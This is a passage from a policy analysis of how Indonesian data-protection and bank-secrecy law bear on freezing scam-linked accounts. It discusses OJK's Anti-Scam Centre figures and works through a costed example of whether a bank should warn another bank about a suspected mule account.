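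The case is harder when a bank freezes an account at the request of a centre that OJK runs. The bank could argue that it is helping with supervision, and if that were right, the account holder would lose the right to object. OJK and the new agency would have to settle this together. A narrow reading of "supervision" would be better, because a bank can stop a scam and still let an innocent person contest the freeze afterwards.

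### Bank secrecy

A disclosure that data-protection law permits can still break bank secrecy law. Indonesian banks must keep information about depositors and their deposits confidential, and directors and employees can face criminal charges for revealing it. Exceptions include criminal proceedings, the customer's consent and the exchange of information between banks.

The exception for exchanges between banks could help them share fraud warnings, but in the 1998 version of the banking law it covered a customer's financial condition and left the decision to the bank's directors. Lawmakers had in mind borrowers who take out the same loan twice, not mule accounts that are emptied within minutes. Parliament revised the rules in a broad financial-sector law in 2023, and Bank Indonesia (2026), the central bank, cites a 2026 amendment to that law, so a bank should check the current wording before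 relying on the exception. OJK could remove most of the doubt by stating that the exception covers warnings about suspected mule accounts and specifying who in the bank may send them.

*Pelindungan Data Pribadi di Bank Indonesia dan Lembaga Jasa Keuangan* (Wardhono, Badrawani and colleagues, 2024) is a central bank working paper that gives only its authors' views. It called for specific rules on data protection in finance, including data sharing between institutions in fraud cases, and for the central bank to coordinate with the future data protection agency.

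### What OJK has done in the meantime

In April 2025 OJK published guidance asking banks to manage AI systems from design through monitoring, with clear accountability and human oversight. A bank can use this guidance to fill some of the gaps in the data-protection rules, for example by setting its own limit for false positives and naming someone who can overrule the model. But the guidance is not a statute, and OJK cannot decide for the data-protection agency whether legitimate interest covers training a model. The government is also preparing a national AI roadmap that would sort systems into low, moderate and high risk, but it is not yet known where fraud detection will fall.

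OJK's more tangible contribution is the Indonesia Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in November 2024. Victims report a scam to the centre, and it contacts the banks and payment firms that received the money so that they can freeze what is left. The centre had received more than 700,000 reports by mid-November 2026, according to Wibowo (2026) in *Ada 700 Ribu Aduan Penipuan Sejak Akhir 2024, Masyarakat Diminta Lapor Scam*. Victims are urged to report within 12 hours, according to the headline.

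On 1 September, Purnama (2026) reported in *OJK Blokir Dana Penipuan Rp724,1 Miliar, 607.210 Rekening Pelaku Dibekukan* that banks had frozen 607,210 accounts holding Rp724.1 billion, of which victims had received Rp204.3 billion. The frozen accounts held about Rp1.2 million each on average, while a Bank Central Asia customer mentioned by Wardhono and colleagues lost Rp68.5 million in 2023. The low average suggests that most of the money has usually left before the freeze, although it hides large differences between accounts.

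Returning frozen money is slow too. By 5 October, banks had blocked a total of Rp811.1 billion and returned Rp207.16 billion, according to Harian Jogja's *OJK Blokir Rp811,1 Miliar Dana Korban Scam, Rp207,16 Miliar Dikembalikan* (2026). In about a month, they had blocked another Rp87 billion and returned less than Rp3 billion. Some delay is unavoidable, because several victims may have paid into the same account and the bank has to work out whose money remains.

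Banks usually freeze an account on the basis of a victim's report and a suspicion, though the headline of Purnama's report describes the frozen accounts as the perpetrators'. If 1% of the freezes were mistakes, about 6,000 of the accounts would belong to innocent people.

More people may soon see such mistakes. OJK plans an app that will let anyone check a phone number, a link or a recipient's account before paying, according to *Anti-Scam OJK Dapat Bantu Masyarakat Verifikasi Transaksi, Bisa Cek Rekening Penipu* (Akhir, 2026). The app could stop scams that no bank would detect in time. It could also show a shopkeeper's customers that her account is under suspicion, and let criminals test whether a mule account is still usable. OJK could limit the damage by listing only accounts that a bank has investigated and by removing errors within the 72 hours that the data-protection rules allow.

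### Whether to warn another bank

Suppose a victim pays Rp60 million into an account at bank A, and within minutes the account holder sends Rp40 million (roughly €2,000) to an account at bank B. An analyst at bank A is 80% sure that the money is stolen. The EU's planned payment rules would require bank A to warn bank B if its suspicion were objectively justified, but in Indonesia bank A has to choose whether to do so.

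In this invented example, a wrongful freeze would cost an innocent recipient Rp5 million in missed payments and lost trade.

| | Do nothing | Report to the Anti-Scam Centre | Warn bank B directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the money if it is stolen | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Expected amount saved | Rp3.2 million | Rp9.6 million | Rp16 million |
| Expected extra harm to an innocent recipient | None | Rp1 million | Rp1 million |
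| Net benefit before legal risk | Rp3.2 million | Rp8.6 million | Rp15 million |

The expected amount saved is 80% × the chance of stopping the money × Rp40 million. A direct warning is expected to save Rp6.4 million more than a report to the centre because it arrives sooner.

If the fine were the maximum of Rp200 billion, a chance of about 1 in 31,000 would be enough to cancel that advantage for bank A. But one careful warning about one person would score low on nearly every factor that determines a fine. If a realistic fine were Rp100 million, the centre would be the better choice only if bank A thought the chance of being fined was above 6.4%.

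This comparison makes sharing look more attractive than it is to bank A, because the benefits and risks fall on different people. The money saved belongs to another bank's customer, while bank A would pay the fine and the analyst could face a criminal charge under the secrecy law. A bank that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to share too little. Limited enforcement weakens that tendency. Wardhono and colleagues count only 98 suspected data-protection cases that the ministry found from 2019 to 2023, and think many more went unreported.

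Bank A can lower the legal risk and keep most of the benefit. Bank B should already have the sender's name and account number, the amount and the time from the payment, so a warning needs to add only the suspicion and the reason for it. The holder's identity number, balance, device data and earlier payments can stay at bank A. The directors should approve this procedure in advance, because if the bank waits a day for legal advice, the money will be gone before the warning arrives.

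Under the regulation's general notice duty, an organisation that receives personal data from someone other than the person concerned must inform that person within 30 working days. Bank B could alert a suspect by complying, so the agency should make an exception for live investigations.

On balance, bank A should report to the centre immediately. It should also send the short warning if its lawyers have confirmed that the secrecy exception covers it. If they have not, reporting only to the centre is better, because OJK's involvement makes a secrecy complaint less likely to succeed.

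The freezes indicate that many banks have made the same choice. They froze hundreds of thousands of accounts before the law's agency had been set up, so legal uncertainty did not stop them from cooperating through the centre. The figures are much weaker evidence about direct warnings between banks. Wardhono and colleagues ask for rules on sharing, which points to a legal gap, but we cannot tell from their request how many warnings banks have held back because of it.
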